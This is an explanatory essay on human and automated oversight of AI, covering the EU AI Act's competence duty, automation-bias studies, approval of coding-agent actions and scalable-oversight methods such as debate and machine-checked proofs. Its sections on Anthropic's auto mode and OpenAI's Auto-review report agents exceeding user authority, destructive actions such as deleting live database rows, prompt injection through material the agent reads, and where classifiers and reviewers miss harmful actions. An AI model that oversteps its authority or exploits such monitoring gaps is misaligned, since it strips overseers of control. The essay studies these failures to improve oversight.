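Watching a random sample of the other 380 recordings would help. If the system has badly underrated 10% of those people, a sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9²⁰) and takes less than three and a half hours to watch. If it has underrated only 2%, the chance falls to about a third. She must also recognise the error when she sees it. Article 14 does not require such a sample, although a provider could include one in its oversight measures.

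### If no competent person is available

Article 26(2) is most naturally read as barring an employer with no competent overseer from using the system, though it does not state this and leaves employers free to organise their own staff. Other parts of Article 26 explicitly restrict use. A public authority "shall not use" a system missing from the EU's register, and a deployer must suspend a system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may create certain serious risks. No similar provision covers an overseer who resigns, goes on holiday or admits that they do not understand the ranking.

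The employer could hire someone from outside. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues note in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, that an overseer can be an external third party. The employer could also set the ranking aside and read the applications itself, though it will not want to if it bought the system because it had too many to read. Setting the ranking aside still seems the safest default, because Article 14 already lets an overseer decide not to use the system.

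The Act does not define competence. It sets no exam, qualification or minimum number of hours. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover which systems count as high-risk and leave the duties of deployers to later guidance. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the drafts make clear that human involvement does not stop a system from being high-risk. An employer therefore cannot escape those duties by pointing to the recruiter's involvement.

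### Do overseers correct the machine?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people cannot reliably do what the policies require, and that the policies can make matters worse by making faulty algorithms seem safe. Some of the evidence came from his own experiments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes one from 2019, in which he and Yiling Chen asked people to make pretrial decisions about criminal defendants. In some conditions, showing participants an algorithm's risk score widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

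The European Commission's Joint Research Centre later ran a large test with professionals, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers and play a game that measured whether they repaid money. They then trained AI models to predict performance on these tasks. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other facts, and the "fair" models left those two out.

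In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these applicants. About a third decided alone, a third with a fair AI and a third with a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. They also showed participants how much weight the AI gave to each characteristic.

The warning did not make participants less likely to follow the generic AI than the fair one. On average, participants favoured women without AI, neither sex with the fair AI, and men with the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

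Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. The researchers therefore describe the problem as aversion to algorithms, not automation bias. Yet the AI's weak influence was enough to change which sex participants favoured. Participants' own stated preferences affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one, so neither AI reduced the effect of personal bias.

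The experiment is an imperfect test of Article 14, because participants were choosing applicants rather than checking a system for discrimination. They earned money when their chosen applicant performed well and nothing for treating applicants fairly, although real recruiters also have targets. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Participants could reject the AI's advice and knew about its bias, but had little reason to act on that knowledge. Article 26(2) does not mention incentives. The European Commission (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

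Kaya and Bogers (2026) write that studies comparing the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted hiring are still scarce. Medicine has more measurements. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. This figure is a share of the errors, so it does not show whether the AI caused more errors than it prevented.

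*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish trial with 105,934 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers. The reading workload also fell by 44%. The trial shows that people and AI can work well together, but it does not show how often the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. The review also covers smaller experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong.

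One study in the review is directly relevant to the duty to train. Doctors trained in AI literacy were still misled by wrong advice from a language model. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it did not solve the problem.

Overseers can also reject good advice. In another trial, doctors with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76% on diagnostic cases, while doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. An overseer who accepted all its answers would have done better on those cases, so being able to override a model is useful only if overseers do it well.

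### Losing the skill to oversee

Oversight may also weaken over time, because people who let AI do a task get less practice at it. Their skill may then decline, or never develop if they are new to the job, and they need that skill to notice when the AI is wrong.

The best measurements come from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Sánchez describes a Polish study of colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomized, so changes in patients or workload might explain some of the drop.

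Pedersen, Mori and colleagues did not find the same effect in a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after the doctors used AI, and counted how often a doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
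|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the Polish drop corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73. The Norwegian 95% confidence intervals were 0.79 to 1.34 for inexperienced doctors and 0.76 to 1.12 for experienced ones, so a drop as large as the Polish one lies just outside both.

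But the two studies counted different growths, and the Norwegian doctors had used AI for only about 90 procedures each if inexperienced and 180 if experienced. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The inexperienced doctors might also have been expected to improve with practice, so a flat result could mean that they learned less than they would have without AI. The evidence supports taking loss of skill seriously, but not assuming that it is large or inevitable.

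Neither study measured whether doctors became worse at catching the AI's errors, which matters most for oversight. Hiring would be even harder to study, because a laboratory can examine a growth, but an employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

### What a duty of competence can achieve

Defenders of the rule can reply that these results are a reason to have it. Without a duty of competence, an employer could have an untrained assistant review the ranking and blame the assistant when something went wrong. Article 26(2) makes the employer responsible for whom it chooses and for the training and authority it gives them. An employer that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. *Better together* makes the related argument that oversight serves fairness partly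 by making someone accountable.

This is a good argument about the things an employer controls. An inspector can find out how many rankings a recruiter handled in a day, whether she could change them and how often she did. Deployers that control the system's automatic logs must keep them for at least six months. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advises companies that they will need evidence of how they use and monitor each system and escalate problems with it.

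The argument is weaker where the employer's interests conflict with the overseer's task. EU law protects people who report breaches of the Act, but Articles 14 and 26 do not specifically protect a recruiter whose manager thinks she overrides the ranking too often. The Act lets countries and collective agreements give workers stronger rights over how employers use AI, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law.

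A company can also produce a training certificate more easily than proof that its overseers catch errors. Green proposed requiring public agencies to show evidence that their planned oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues for a similar requirement, citing an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations even after an explanation and repeated use. The article acknowledges that oversight sometimes works, as when child welfare workers corrected an algorithm's wrong advice.

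The employer in the hiring example could run such a test with little effort. It could add 20 recordings that the system is known to have scored wrongly and count how many the recruiter corrects. If she corrects 16, her estimated catch rate is 80%, but with so few recordings the true rate could plausibly be between about 56% and 94%. The test is too imprecise to compare two good recruiters, but it would identify one who simply accepts the ranking.

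## Programmers approving the actions of coding agents

In August 2026 Anthropic published a test much like the one proposed for the recruiter. A research firm showed each approver one dangerous request and recorded whether they refused it. The approvers were people working with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to do software work largely by itself. To fix a bug, for example, the agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands on the computer, looks at the results and chooses its next step.

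### Why there are so many prompts

Before a step that could have lasting effects, a coding agent may have to show the user a permission prompt with the command or edit, which the user approves or rejects. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code originally required approval for every file change and every shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). To fix one bug, an agent might edit several files, install a missing package and rerun the tests after each change, so the prompts add up to dozens or hundreds a day. A programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

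The command shown in a prompt is also not always enough to tell a programmer what will happen. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean && make", which deletes old build files and rebuilds the program. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project, so the same prompt can lead to the removal of only files that the computer can regenerate in one project, and of the source code and its history in another. A programmer could check that file, but is unlikely to do so a hundred times a day.

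Many users have stopped reviewing each action. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 practitioners, of whom 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Programmers who carefully review the code their agents write are not much more careful when approving the agents' actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than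 those who did not (70% against 43%). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

For Anthropic's study, the research firm hired 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier in its "auto mode", a second AI model that decides whether the agent's actions may go ahead.

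The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The testers and the classifier therefore both rejected 137 commands.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
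| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, people as attentive as the testers would have to review about 175,000 prompts to stop one dangerous command that the classifier had let through.

The testers were also least useful where the classifier failed. They refused 14.6% of the commands it blocked but only 6 of the 116 it missed (5.2%). If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. The most likely reason is that some commands looked harmless, so both the testers and the classifier missed them.

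Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. This is good evidence of approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot explain most of the misses, since testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Some may not have understood the commands, whereas the Utah judges who approved warrants in under a minute had been trained to evaluate them. Other testers may never have read the prompts closely.

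### How far to trust the result

The testers had less reason to be careful than programmers working on their own projects, because they had no files to lose and could reasonably assume that a test environment contained nothing valuable. However, people usually try harder when they know they are being evaluated. The true catch rate of working programmers could be well above 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher to match the classifier's.

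The planted commands probably made the test easier than real work for both approvers. When an agent does damage, it has often gone further than the user wanted while carrying out the task, so its action may look like a sensible part of that task. The planted commands were chosen because they were clearly dangerous, so they did not test whether an approver would notice this kind of action.

Anthropic's article also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which a fair comparison would need. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' sessions. The classifier clearly did not reach 89% by blocking nearly everything, but the 89% and 0.4% figures come from different tests.

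Anthropic designed the comparison, sells the product that did better in it, and has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. According to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The software developer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the commands and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

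Anthropic supports the experiment with data from real sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode when he works on live systems. If many people do the same, serious accidents will be more common in manual sessions simply because more can go wrong in them.

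### Fewer and larger questions

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The agent writes a plan, describing what it intends to do, after studying the project and before editing any code. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely.

That is plausible, but a rejection rate measures judgement no better than an approval rate does. Someone may reject a plan because it is too complicated or because they have changed their mind. Rejecting a plan is also easy, since the menu offers "No, keep planning" and the user can then say what to change. The 39% does not show that people would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

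Programmers are well placed to judge from a plan whether the agent has understood them. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers said they had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, compared with 34% who had done so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. In the same survey, 65% wanted an agent to check with them about changes to critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to do so when instructions were ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users reject an entire approach as well as a single action, which would give ordinary approval prompts some of the benefit of a plan.

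*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people judge better when asked less often. Its 113 participants, who did not work in software, each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed every action, and another reviewed only the ten that a model forwarded. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

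| Arrangement | Average prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model passes on doubtful actions | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model forwarded all seven unrequested actions to people in the second group, so they saw the same bad requests among fewer good ones, but they were no better at refusing them. The broad rules did worst, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when asked. They may have felt that setting the rules had already protected them, though Yan did not test this.

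The experiment suggests that asking fewer questions is not enough by itself. It doesn't rule out a benefit from fewer prompts, because 18 decisions are too few to produce the fatigue that builds up over 50, and setting a general rule differs from reading a plan for a particular task. Yan's participants blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did, perhaps because Yan's prompts described consequences in plain language instead of showing a command, but the tasks and people were too different for a firm conclusion.

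A plan cannot list every command, because the agent discovers some of what it needs to do only as it works. Something still has to check the individual actions after the user approves the plan.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic first released auto mode in March 2026, made it the default on several plans in August, and later extended this to new interactive sessions on all of them. Anthropic's documentation from late November describes a fixed order of checks:

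1. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, block it or require a prompt. It ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run almost anything, such as permission for every Python command.
2. It then approves actions that only read information, and most edits inside the project folder, where programmers can usually review and undo changes.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.
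4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something, a protection that judges lack when they hear only from the applicant. Anthropic also removes the results of earlier actions, which may contain hostile text. As a result, the classifier sometimes cannot tell where the agent found the name of something the agent is trying to delete.

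The original version worked in two stages. A quick filter, told to block when in doubt, missed 6.6% of a small set of 52 harmful actions from real sessions and stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions. The classifier then reasoned more carefully about the actions the filter had stopped, which reduced false refusals to 0.4% but raised the share of harmful actions missed to 17%. Anthropic accepted this increase in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

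By default, the classifier blocks actions such as changing a live system, deleting data from cloud storage in bulk, sending private data outside the project, and destroying files that existed before the session. It also stops the agent from approving its own code, merging code that no human has approved, or disabling tests that protect security, which would remove other approval gates.

The user can lift many of these blocks but must be specific. For example, "you can force-push" does not authorise the agent to overwrite a shared record of changes. The user has to name the branch, and the approval normally covers one action. The classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

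Claude Code returns the decision to the user after repeated blocks and whenever one of the user's rules requires a prompt. If the classifier gives no answer, Claude Code blocks the action. The classifier also treats instructions the user gives in conversation, such as "don't push", as limits, but it may lose them when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a written blocking rule for any limit that must hold.

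In most of its early misses, the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, someone who asks the agent to "clean up" a set of changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite their history. The user would know immediately whether they had agreed, so a well-chosen question to them could still help.

### What independent tests found

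In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the first version of auto mode on this weakness. They wrote 128 requests in which the goal was clear but the target, extent or risk was not, and examined 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority. More than a third of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, and the classifier never checked those edits.

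Even among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the acceptable ones, so its decisions on these requests were no better than chance. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous cases, so the result does not contradict Anthropic's figure of 17% for ordinary use. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April, so the 81% figure may no longer apply.

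In a more recent test of missing information, Wu, Chen and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool in the project secretly deleted or overwrote an important file, and 102 matching tasks with a harmless tool. The user's request and the command were the same in each pair. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The researchers used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the result doesn't measure the product as Anthropic sells it. But any approver who sees only the command faces the same problem.

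The proposed solution is to run the command first in an isolated copy of the project, then give the approver a short report of what changed. If the approver refuses, the system discards the changes. Using this method inside Claude Code reduced harmful outcomes to 6.9%. In a separate comparison, the same AI approver wrongly blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks when it had the full conversation but no report, and 1% when it had both. Seeing more of the conversation had mainly made the approver more likely to block tasks, while the report let it distinguish harmless tasks from harmful ones.

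The method has limits. Restoring a folder cannot undo a sent email, so the system has to cut the command off from the network during the trial run. The same researchers built the method and this set of tasks, and they tested only automated approvers. Human approvers who read such a report would presumably benefit too.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar mode for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. It relies more on a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a second agent reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox, for example to use the network or edit files elsewhere.

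*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280, and the automatic reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone 720 times. The reviewer caught 90.3% of invented test cases in which an agent went too far.

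OpenAI's reviewer normally receives the results of earlier actions and the agent's visible messages, and can look up missing facts. This gives it more evidence than Anthropic's classifier has, but also gives hostile or misleading text more ways to reach it. OpenAI interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve a retry of one exact action, but the reviewer still checks it and may refuse again.

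Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode with OpenAI's Auto-review on 72 scenarios in which material the agent read contained hostile instructions. None of the attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review. The results are weak evidence about which approver is better, because most of the difference came from the models. Only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the Claude models with permission checks switched off. OpenAI also updated Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

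Neither company claims that its reviewer guarantees safety. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review does not defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look routine or do damage inside the sandbox.

### What people still review

Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In March it wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checked every action. The August study does not contradict this, because it measured how typical testers behave, not what a careful expert can do.

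Some customers follow similar rules. The Gusto engineer checks each action by hand when he works on live systems. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, does not let auto mode approve emails or chat messages. These people review a few actions whose consequences they understand, so they should be able to give each one more attention.

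The advice works only if people who switch to manual approval read the prompts. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65 developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven kinds of action, they reported approving without close review more often than other developers did.

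## Experiments in helping people judge work beyond their skill

A programmer can usually find out what a command does by reading it carefully, but careful reading is not enough when an AI system's work is harder than anything its approver could produce or follow. AI researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of how a weaker judge, human or machine, can evaluate the work of a stronger system. The problem also affects training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that developers train models partly on people's judgements of their answers, and that these judgements are expensive and may come from people less capable than the model. If those people can't tell correct answers from convincing wrong ones, training may reward the wrong ones.

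Researchers can use today's models to study the problem by choosing a subject that the AI knows better than the judge does, and on which experts already know the right answers. They can then measure how often the judge is right with and without help. This is called sandwiching, because the AI's ability lies between the judge's and the experts'.

### Debate, critique and decomposition

Suppose an AI system has written a program to move a hospital's patient records to a new database, and the approver is a manager who cannot program.

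In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, one AI system argues that the program is safe to run and an equally capable one argues that it isn't. They answer each other over several rounds, and then the manager picks a winner. The manager hears both sides, which judges in secret surveillance cases usually don't. If training rewards only the winner, each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and the dispute may narrow to something the manager can check. For example, one system might claim that the program merges the records of patients who have the same name and date of birth. The manager can look for such a pair in a test run without understanding the code.

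Critique uses only one adviser, which lists flaws in the work for the manager to check. Checking a flaw is often much easier than finding it. However, the adviser may miss a flaw or invent one, and no second system corrects it.

Decomposition splits the task into parts that the manager can check, such as whether every patient in the old database appears in the new one, whether the dates are still correct after the change of format, and whether the program deletes anything before copying it. If a part is still too hard, someone can split it again. But a manager who judges each part correctly 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of judging all 100 parts of a task correctly (0.99¹⁰⁰), if the errors are independent. The parts may also fail when combined, even if each works on its own.

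Debate rests on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how this assumption can fail when a dishonest debater builds an argument from so many plausible steps that the honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty step. Researchers have since proposed forms of debate that should make this tactic harder, but their work is mostly theoretical.

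### What the early experiments tested

In the first experiments with people, the judges mainly lacked information, because they answered questions about a long text they had not read in full. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave judges short written arguments for a right and a wrong answer, and the judges did no better. Showing them relevant extracts from the text did help.

In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a text over several rounds. The debaters could read the whole text and quote from it, while the judges saw only the quotes. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for one answer, whether or not it was right. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question.

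Quotations probably account for much of this success. A debater could show the judge a sentence that helped settle the question, and software marked which quotations were genuine. An approver who has all the facts but cannot interpret them needs a different kind of help. According to the review of this research in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate does not consistently beat asking the judge directly when the debaters have no text that is hidden from the judge.

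OpenAI ran the best-known early tests of AI-written critiques. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues showed people critiques of summaries, and the people found about 50% more flaws than they did unaided. The researchers also saw signs that the models could detect flaws that their critiques left out. Two years later, Nat McAleese and colleagues tested a critic for computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The drop in imaginary bugs may help an approver more, since each one could lead them to refuse sound work.

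The classic decomposition project is a book summariser that Jeff Wu and colleagues built at OpenAI in 2021. The model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries until it had covered the whole book. People could judge each step without reading the book. But the final summaries matched the quality of human-written ones in only about 5% of cases, and they often read like lists of events, so checking each passage did not ensure that the whole made sense. The project aimed to train a model, so it did not measure whether splitting up a task helps a judge make the right decision.

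### People judging unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues tested how debate affected 507 people's judgements about science and technology outside their expertise. Each person saw a true and a false statement about one of ten subjects, such as supersonic aircraft or mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half started with a mistaken belief about the subject in general. Participants chose between the statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argued both sides in three turns of at most 100 words each.

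A comparison group questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the false statement in half the sessions. A judge who always believed the adviser would therefore be right half the time.

| Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but part of it may be a return towards chance, because guessing would produce 50% and the debate group started well below that. The percentages imply that the group had only 92 members, so its true accuracy after a debate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 68%. The nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could also be chance. Debate probably helped, but these judges still chose the false statement about 42% of the time.

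Combining judgements worked better. When the researchers combined each group's votes into one decision, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not help, as their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards. An organisation with several approvers might therefore do better to collect their votes separately than to hold a meeting.

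In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Those who read a debate were about ten percentage points more accurate than those who had a single adviser. Debate helped people with mainstream beliefs more than sceptics, although the sceptics had more mistakes to correct.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) looked at a more ordinary situation, in which people see an AI system's answer and know that it is usually but not always right. Neither of its two studies found an overall advantage for the help it tested, though showing people arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the AI was wrong. In the second study, people who researched the question online became more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, and their judgment did not improve.

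The same paper proposes comparing a judge who has help with one who accepts the AI's answer every time. Many oversight experiments use a weaker comparison, such as the judge's own unaided score. If the AI is right 90% of the time, help that raises a judge from 60% to 80% looks like a success, but the judge would score higher by accepting every answer. The same is true of the doctors who did worse with GPT-4's help than GPT-4 did alone. However, always accepting the answer gives a catch rate of zero, which matters most if the remaining 10% includes deliberate deception or a rare disaster.

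### Letting the judge say "I can't tell"

Participants in the study by Carro and colleagues had to pick one of two statements. Real approvers can often refuse, ask for more evidence or pass the decision on, so a forced choice may understate how well they could do. The researchers estimated the effect of abstaining by discarding judgements below a confidence threshold.

Across the debate and group discussion experiments, 61.3% of all judgements were correct. Among judgements with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74% were correct. Raising the minimum to 85 increased accuracy only to 75% and left 27.6% of all judgements. Those with confidence below 85 were correct about 56% of the time, since (61.3 − 0.276 × 75) / 0.724 ≈ 56.

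Confidence therefore helps identify which requests an approver should escalate, but it is a poor reason to approve something dangerous, because a quarter of the most confident judgements were still wrong. The calculation also assumes that people would report their confidence the same way if a low rating meant losing the decision to someone else.

Debate did not reliably improve accuracy when a weaker AI model replaced the human judge, much as a classifier replaces the user in coding tools. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%. But Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be due to chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. All are older models, and most had far more knowledge of the subjects than the human judges did, so debate could add less.

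AI judges on panels also tended to conform to the majority. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, the judge in the minority changed its answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for judges in the majority, and overall accuracy fell. But panels of seven judges drawn from a mix of five models improved when they deliberated.

Methods that help people judge work beyond their skill may become less effective as AI systems get stronger. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studied four contests in which one AI model oversees another. For the same difference in ability between the two models, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but its success rate fell in all four contests as the overseen model became stronger.

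### Proofs that the approver need not follow

In a debate, the approver still has to decide who is right. A machine-checked proof can remove that task for some questions. Someone first writes a precise claim, such as that a program never crashes, in a formal language. A person or an AI then writes a proof, and a small program called a kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the approver doesn't have to understand it or trust whoever wrote it.

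Such proofs used to be rare because they took so much expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced in October that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. (A library is a collection of code that other programs use.) Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how it worked:

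1. The project started from tests that developers already had. Each test, called a fuzz harness, is a short program that feeds random data to the library to see if it crashes.
2. Software combined the library and the test into one program, adding checks that turn hidden memory errors into crashes.
3. It then automatically generated the statement to prove, which is roughly that the test ends normally for every input smaller than 64 megabytes.
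4. Claude wrote a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and the kernel of a proof assistant called Rocq checked it.
5. If Claude found a real bug, it repaired the library and proved the new version.

The project covered 239 tests and found hundreds of bugs, including some that random testing would probably miss because they appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. Claude could have cheated in the fifth step by rewriting a library to do almost nothing, so that it would never crash. The project therefore penalised repairs, logged them all and had them audited.

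The kernel cannot check whether "this test never crashes" is the right thing to prove. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library they wrote for the purpose, which lets a program open a stream of data, read it in pieces and close it. The test opens the stream, reads once and closes it, and one can prove that this never crashes.

Suppose the stream contains 64 bytes and a program requests 40 bytes twice. The first request works and leaves 24 bytes. The library should compare the second request with the remaining 24 bytes, but it uses the original 64 and allows the request. It then reads 16 bytes past the end of the data, which could crash the program or expose private information. The proof is correct, but it covers a program that reads once, and ordinary programs read many times.

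This example shows that an approver who sees the label "verified" must ask which uses of the library the label covers, though it does not show that any of the 123 libraries contains such a bug. Some of the project's tests check for more than crashes, for instance that compressing and then decompressing a file gives back the original. But a faulty compressor that left every file unchanged would also pass that test.

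Lim and colleagues propose tests that cover every permitted sequence of calls to a library, and have released them for 29 libraries. Proofs about these tests would establish much more but are harder to write. Someone also has to decide which sequences are permitted. Lim and colleagues have AI agents work this out from the code and documentation, and check the result by hand.

A second project shows how much people may still have to check. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The kernel of the proof assistant Lean checked the proofs, which run to about 6.5 million lines. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which describe the required properties and the processor's behaviour. That is about 1/250 of the length of the proofs,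 but it would still fill 650 pages at 40 lines a page, and only a specialist could judge it.

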